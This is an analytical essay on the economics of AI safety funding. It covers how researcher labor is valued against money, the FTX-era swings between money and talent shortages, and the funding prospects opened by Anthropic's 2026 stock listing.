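Estimates of the total resources going into AI safety depend heavily on the exchange rate the analyst picks between dollars and researcher labor. For example, a field might spend $60 million a year on everything except researchers' pay and have 300 researcher-years of labor. If each researcher-year is worth $1 million before subtracting pay, the field receives $60 million + $300 million, or $360 million. If each is worth $250,000, it receives $60 million + $75 million, or $135 million, which is more than 60% lower even though spending and the number of researchers are the same.

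Wages are easy to count twice because published grant totals usually mix pay with other spending. Suppose the 300 researchers earn $100,000 each, bringing the field's full budget to $90 million, of which $30 million is their pay. An analyst who adds $300 million of labor to the $90 million gets $390 million, which counts the $30 million once as money and again as part of the work it paid for.

An analyst can avoid this by removing pay from the budget, as in the $360 million total, or by keeping the full budget and subtracting pay from each researcher's value. In the second method, the researchers are worth $900,000 each, or $270 million together, and adding the $90 million budget again gives $360 million.

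The mistake matters more when the exchange rate is low, inflating the total by 8% when a researcher is worth $1 million and by 22% when a researcher is worth $250,000. An analyst who updates an old total after a funding crash without removing the overlap will understate the fall. If the budget covers only philanthropic grants, it excludes the wages of researchers employed by AI companies, so the analyst should count their work at its full value, without subtracting their pay.

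Multiplying every researcher by the same figure also hides the differences between them. If 30 of the 300 are leaders worth $3 million a year and the other 270 are worth $150,000, their combined work is worth about $130 million a year, or $435,000 each on average. Applying the leaders' figure to everyone would give $900 million. The 2018 survey and Todd's 2021 estimates are especially easy to misuse this way because their most striking figures are for the scarcest people.

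A field can also seem to shrink while it grows if the analyst converts each year's labor to dollars at that year's own exchange rate. Suppose spending excluding pay rises from $60 million to $72 million and researcher-years rise from 300 to 360, while the rate falls from $1 million to $250,000 per researcher-year. The combined total drops from $360 million to $162 million, although the field has 20% more of both. Economists who measure growth in national income avoid the equivalent error by valuing both years at the same prices.

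Fixing the rate solves that problem, but whether the field appears to have grown can still depend on the rate chosen. In the earlier illustration, money falls from $60 million to $30 million and researcher-years rise from 300 to 360. Total resources rise from $360 million to $390 million if a researcher-year is valued at $1 million, but fall from $135 million to $120 million if it is valued at $250,000. The two totals are equal at $500,000, which is within the range that the bar calculation gives for 2021 to 2023.

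Adding the two inputs at a fixed rate also treats money and people as perfect substitutes. The table compares that sum with the output of the constant-elasticity model, assuming that doubling both inputs doubles the output.

| Rate before the change | Simple sum | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | +8% | +6% | +4% | −3% |
| $250,000 | −11% | −15% | −19% | −26% |

The simple sum is always too optimistic here, because the extra people are less useful without the money that would have supported them. At $1 million a researcher, it gives 8% growth for the field, but output would have fallen slightly if σ was 0.5.

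## How long does a judgment about the scarce resource stay true?

An estimate of how much money an additional researcher is worth can stay accurate long enough to guide a grant, which lasts months, but still mislead a graduate choosing a career, which lasts decades. The table lists the main public judgments about whether money or people were scarce. It counts each one as lasting until its author or a funder reported something different, or until events clearly made it out of date.

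| Date | Judgment | What changed | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Todd: the shortage of people will grow for two to five years | Between 2017 and 2019, Todd thinks people may be catching up | 2 to 4 years |
| July 2021 | Todd: the overhang will last at least five years | Todd writes that it seems to have gone | 12 months |
| Late 2021 | Wentworth: alignment research has money | Wentworth reports that grantmakers are short of it | Under 2 years |
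| November 2021 | GiveWell: global health has more money than good grants | GiveWell expects a shortage | 8 months |
| July 2022 | Cotton-Barratt: the longtermist overhang will last a while | FTX fails | 4 months |
| July 2023 | Wentworth: alignment grantmakers are short of money, perhaps for long | The Long-Term Future Fund's gap narrows in September; Open Philanthropy later calls its 2024 spending too slow | 2 to 18 months, depending on the funder |
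| May 2026 | lukeprog: grantmakers are scarce and money is not | Nothing yet | 7 months so far |

The 2015 judgment probably stayed true the longest because the donors hardly changed. In his July 2021 article for 80,000 Hours, Todd wrote that committed money had grown slowly because no new donor as large as Good Ventures had appeared for several years. Then the donors' wealth jumped, and none of the judgments from 2021 or 2022 stayed true for two years.

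Todd based his five-year forecast on who might join the movement. He thought another donor giving about $100 million a year would probably arrive soon, adding roughly 40% to the money while the number of people grew 15% a year. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of a new donor as large as Good Ventures within five years. Todd expected the overhang to shrink eventually, because growing the membership tenfold looked easier than growing the money tenfold, but he thought that could take 20 years. He knew that FTX might lose 80% of its value. By his formula, such a loss would still have left a surplus of $435 million a year, which may be why the risk didn't shorten his forecast.

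Todd's five-year forecast from July 2021 ran to July 2026, and by then AI safety had plenty of money again. He was roughly right about where the field would be, but the forecast was no use to a researcher who needed a grant in the summer of 2023.

Cotton-Barratt's account was vaguer but closer to what happened. He wrote that a funding overhang can end while donors still hold large unspent sums, because they have to decide how much to spend now and how much to keep. Open Philanthropy was in that position in early 2023. Wentworth was the most cautious of the three. In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, he suggested that researchers might have moved into the field a bit faster than funders, who would catch up later, but he allowed that the shortage might be "the new normal". Funders did catch up, mostly because the largest existing one hired staff and raised its budget.

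### Why money moves faster than people

FTX's fortune disappeared in about two weeks, while training programs and organizations take years to build. Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has recalled that its first grant to the program that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when some people connected with a student initiative at Stanford ran it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By 2026, MATS was running several cohorts a year with around 100 people in each.

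The delay can turn one shortage into the other even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose donors can suddenly pay for 200 researchers in a field that has 80. Training programs open, and 60 more people qualify each year from the second year on. At the start of the third year, the donors lose half their money.

| Year | Salaries donors can pay | Qualified people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 80 | 120 empty posts |
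| 2 | 200 | 140 | 60 empty posts |
| 3 | 100 | 200 | 100 people without posts |

The people who qualify in year 3 started training in year 2, when 60 posts were still empty. If the programs respond by closing and the money returns in year 5, the field is short of people again. Something like the first three rows happened in AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for SERI MATS participants in 2022, and a year later it could not afford to fund all the good ones.

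### Careers chosen on 2022 terms

For someone choosing between research and earning to give, the damage from relying on an outdated judgment depended on how good a researcher they would be. By the funding-bar calculation, an ordinary researcher's work was worth $900,000 a year in 2021 and $233,000 a year in early 2023, after subtracting their pay. So an engineer who could donate $150,000 a year would have done more good as a researcher at either date.

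With invented figures, an engineer who would be half as productive at research might do work worth $400,000 a year after pay in 2021 but only $67,000 in 2023. Switching to research would have looked clearly right in 2021 and clearly wrong two years later, although nothing about the engineer had changed. This pattern fits what FAR AI said in 2023 about people with excellent earning prospects and a limited fit for the field.

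Going back to the well-paid jobs that people had given up was also harder than it would have been in 2021. Technology companies were laying off staff at the same time as research grants were becoming scarcer.

Career advice also lagged. 80,000 Hours added a brief update to Todd's article in August 2022. In May 2023, six months after FTX failed, it added a note linking to changes in its advice.

One EA Forum commenter recalled in 2026 that many people had quit earning to give to start AI safety organizations, and then the money vanished. The commenter guessed that "maybe 100s" had made costly decisions that were hard to reverse. Nobody has counted them, but the Future Fund had made only 76 AI grants by June 2022, so a figure in the hundreds must include people in other fields or people who moved in the hope of a grant.

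Donors who had kept their savings in cash did better. Todd had suggested saving until the overhang shrank. Someone who followed that advice and gave $10,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2023 brought it $30,000, including Open Philanthropy's match.

### Money returns, 2024 to 2026

Money for small grants stayed scarce for longer than money for large ones. In 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another fictionalized list of projects at or just below its funding bar. The list included $60,000 for six months of research on detecting deception in language models, and $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* put the minimum viable budget for such work at well over $1 million a year, and estimated that $1 million buys about ten person-years. It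 also argued that other funders probably would not take over everything the fund did soon, because proposed replacements often failed quickly or ended up with a narrower purpose.

By January 2025, an organization's access to money depended heavily on one donor's preferences. Todd wrote that month that Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy, supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding, and that many groups got about 80% of their budgets from it. Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on possible AI sentience, and organizations linked to the rationalist community around LessWrong. An organization in one of those areas could badly need money while Open Philanthropy was looking for more technical research to support.

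Spending on technical research then grew quickly. A former Open Philanthropy grantmaker put the technical team's grants at $40 million in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, while the team roughly tripled in size. Open Philanthropy's own figure for 2024 was nearer $50 million. Staff thought the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. They were judging their own recent grants, and research can take years to prove useful, but growth in spending without a drop in effectiveness is what one would expect if a shortage of staff time had been limiting spending.

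In May 2026, lukeprog expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money into AI grants that year. In 2022, the main funders' AI safety grants totaled $117 million. Coefficient Giving's team was also advising dozens of other funders, some with billions to give, but it routinely hired fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds. It extended the deadline for the latest round because too few people had applied, and it had closed a standing call for proposals because staff had no time to run it while also searching for founders.

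### The Anthropic listing

An even larger sum may follow. In April 2026, members of the movement were already discussing how a stock market listing by Anthropic would affect AI safety funding. An Anthropic employee warned them that many companies prepare to list but never do, and advised them to be very cautious about career decisions that depended on a listing.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began the next day (Anthropic 2026). Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of the 980 million shares offered, for about $2 billion. The company sold the rest and kept the proceeds.

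Most of the charitable money is still in shares, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns, holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, and has announced no timetable for giving them away. About half of the staff take part in a donation program in which the company matches the shares they pledge, giving three for every one pledged by longer-serving employees. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, which would bring in another $53 billion from the company.

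Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values those pledges at $112 billion at the offering price. The company's filing describes them as voluntary and revocable.

The estimated value of the founders' pledge has changed a lot in one year. The October figure in the table comes from Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The figures after November 18 are Pollard's $112 billion scaled by the share price.

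| Date in 2026 | Price | Founders' pledge, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| February | Company valued at $380 billion | 38 |
| October 26 | Latest private price | 79 |
| November 18 | $83.00, offering | 112 |
| November 19 | $111.50, opening trade | 150 |
| November 24 | $75.61, day's low | 102 |
| December 4 | $91.88, close | 124 |

The shares reached their low on the fourth day of trading, when they closed at $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). The December 4 price comes from *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (EconoTimes, 2026). The shares rose 11% that day, so they must have closed slightly below $83 the day before.

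Anthropic's listing came after a turbulent stretch for the AI industry. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) reported that many people saw the company as a proxy for the sector and had hoped its debut would help the industry recover. According to Pollard, the sector's volatility, including recent turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia, made skeptics doubt how much money there would be to give away.

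A price fall alone is unlikely to erase this money the way FTX's failure erased its founders' fortune. Even if Anthropic's shares fell 93% from the offering price, to about $6, the founders' pledge would still match the little over $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed across all causes since 2014. The larger uncertainties are whether the owners will give and what they will give to. If the founders spent 5% of $112 billion on AI safety over ten years, AI safety would get $560 million a year, more than half of what lukeprog expected from Good Ventures in 2026. But they could also give it all to other causes, such as global health.

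The company's early gifts offer little guidance. Canelakes lists $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at charities. None of these gifts pays for research on preventing AI catastrophes. Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates for AI safeguards, has received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026.

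Little of the pledged stock can be sold or given away yet. The restriction on most employees could last until May 17, 2027, or end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders' restriction could last until November 18, 2027, or end after the third-quarter results. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends gifts to charities. These funds have no yearly payout requirement, so pledged money could stay in them for a long time.

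OpenAI may add more funding. One EA Forum commenter calculated that the OpenAI Foundation's 25.8% stake was worth about $220 billion when investors valued the company at $850 billion. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe made a rough estimate, reported by Pollard, that the leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving.

Some charities are preparing anyway. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has secured investment in a supply of phones so it can enroll more recipients quickly. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

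### Research money and political money

Some people in AI safety think the field's research charities now have plenty of money while its political groups are short of it. American tax law is part of the reason. A charity can receive tax-deductible gifts and foundation grants but can do only limited lobbying. Another kind of nonprofit, the 501(c)(4), can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Good Ventures is a private foundation, so it cannot pay for election campaigns and can do very little for lobbying groups. The sequel to a widely read April 2026 post on the coming windfall went further, urging individuals to stop donating to AI safety research and give to lobbying groups instead.

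The Anthropic shares could widen this gap, since donor-advised funds mostly pay charities. They may also leave some advocates much better funded than others. Public First Action's $40 million is more than the Future Fund's $32 million for all AI safety work in 2022, so at least one political group is well funded. Critics of Anthropic predict that its founders and staff will not pay for campaigns to halt AI development, because such campaigns would threaten the company that made them rich. If the critics are right, the shortage is worst for the advocates who most oppose Anthropic.

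The makeup of funders' teams may also matter. One critic counted four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate among AI safety grantmakers, and thought this explained why nobody was drafting good policy ideas into law or arguing for them. A governance grantmaker replied that advocates learn less from experience than people expect, because it is hard to tell which efforts changed a policy. That reply also weakens the case for spending much more on advocacy, since funders could not easily tell whether the money had worked.

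Some research groups don't feel well funded, either. Scott Alexander gave five examples of organizations in research, training or journalism that could each use another $10 million, and lukeprog accepted that good groups could still have funding gaps. "Flush" seems a fair description of research that Coefficient Giving likes and has had time to review.

### Senior researchers or grantmakers?

People also disagree about which kind of worker is now the scarcest. Some say grantmakers, because each one handles so much money. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each handles an average of $17 million to $33 million, and an empty post can leave that much unspent.

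The case that senior researchers are the scarce resource comes from the training programs. A review of hiring needs from spring 2026 projected that AI safety fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. In 2022, McAleese had counted about 300 technical researchers in the field. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places empty. Most graduates are junior and need supervision, but employers don't have enough experienced people to supervise them, so they choose only the few who can work alone. The review also found that experienced operations managers were scarce, and it had almost no public information about what policy organizations needed.

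Both shortages draw on the same small group. Anyone with six years' experience in AI safety in 2026 joined in 2020, when the field had about 50 full-time technical researchers. Donors can recruit experienced people from other professions, but according to the review, those who knew how to run things often lacked background in the field. When a senior researcher becomes a grantmaker, junior staff lose a supervisor.

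Hiring grantmakers first would probably release more money in the short run. But much of it would go to founders and research leads, whom grantmakers already struggle to recruit, so the shortage would partly move from the funders to the organizations they fund. How much is unclear, because nobody publishes how long these posts stay open.

### Spending far more without repeating 2022

In December 2025, as talk of a windfall spread, an EA Forum user named Jenn revisited the spring 2022 complaints about easy money and people faking an interest to get it. Jenn argued that the movement had barely begun to discuss what abundant funding does to a community built on trust when FTX's collapse cut the discussion short. Jenn thought the problems had persisted while funding was scarce and that new money might make them much worse.

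Commenters replied that conflicts of interest worried them more than students scamming free trips. FTX's business had nothing to do with AI safety, apart from its investment in Anthropic, but the new donors would own shares in companies the field is supposed to scrutinize. An organization that hopes for their money might avoid criticizing Anthropic or supporting a pause in AI development, even if no one asked it to. One commenter proposed that organizations disclose how much of their funding comes from people with large stakes in AI companies.

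Funders may still have reason to spend fast. lukeprog wrote that many employees of leading AI companies expected AI to fully automate AI research within a year or two. If they are right, money held until 2029 may arrive too late to matter, and a funder should accept more failed grants to avoid that. A funder who expects decades of useful work should be more patient, since careless spending now leaves less money for better projects later. MacAskill made a similar case for ambition in 2022, but he relied mainly on the donors' wealth staying large. lukeprog's argument would still hold if Anthropic's shares fell, but not if AI progress were delayed for a long time.

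A forum post from 2026 proposed a compromise in which funders pay for a project's early growth and give more only if there is evidence that the project can use it. The Future Fund had wanted to support projects in roughly this way, but most applicants for its largest sums asked for everything at once. Staged grants would also limit the harm from a funding crash, because fewer people would have signed leases or left jobs because of a multi-year promise. However, they require more staff time per dollar, which funders lack.

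### Signs of a change

The table shows which signs of the funding reversal appeared early. It compares their timing with Wentworth's July 2023 post, when many people in the field first heard that alignment grantmakers were short of money.

| Sign | What it did | Months before July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund | Doubled from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 | About 12 |
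| Open Philanthropy's assets | Fell about 40% between the end of 2021 and July 2022 | 12 |
| The Long-Term Future Fund's threshold | Rose from 2.0 to 2.5 at the end of 2022 | 7 |
| Open Philanthropy's longtermist bar | Rose at the start of 2023 | 6 |
| Good grants waiting for money | The fund held back about 40% of the grants above its bar | 0 |

Application numbers changed early but are easy to misread, because a widely advertised fund attracts applications with no chance of funding. A better measure is how much it would cost to fund every application above a fixed score. At the Long-Term Future Fund, that cost was clearly higher by the summer of 2023 than before FTX failed. Funders' thresholds for approving grants are more direct evidence, but outsiders rarely see them in time. The Long-Term Future Fund published its thresholds only when it was already appealing for donations.

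Unfunded grants above the bar appeared too late to serve as a warning in 2023. They would be a more useful signal if funders reported why each one was waiting. Projects waiting for review suggest that the field needs grantmakers, while approved projects waiting for money suggest that it needs donors. At Coefficient Giving in 2026, projects were waiting for review.

Unfilled senior posts can reveal a shortage of people long before anyone discusses it. Open Philanthropy lost three technical grantmakers in 2021, but most outsiders learned how understaffed the team was only from job advertisements in the autumn of 2023. A shortage also shows publicly when a hiring round ends with posts unfilled or a deadline is extended for lack of applicants.

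Large training programs can also bring back a shortage of money, even without a crash. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows stay in the field, which is probably too high a rate for shorter programs. If it held for all the 2026 fellows, 1,600 to 2,000 of them would stay, and paying them $100,000 each would add $160 million to $200 million to the field's yearly costs. After five or six such years, the added yearly pay would roughly equal the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to grant in 2026, although AI companies and governments will pay some of these people. The 2026 fellows will be looking for work before most Anthropic employees can give away their shares.
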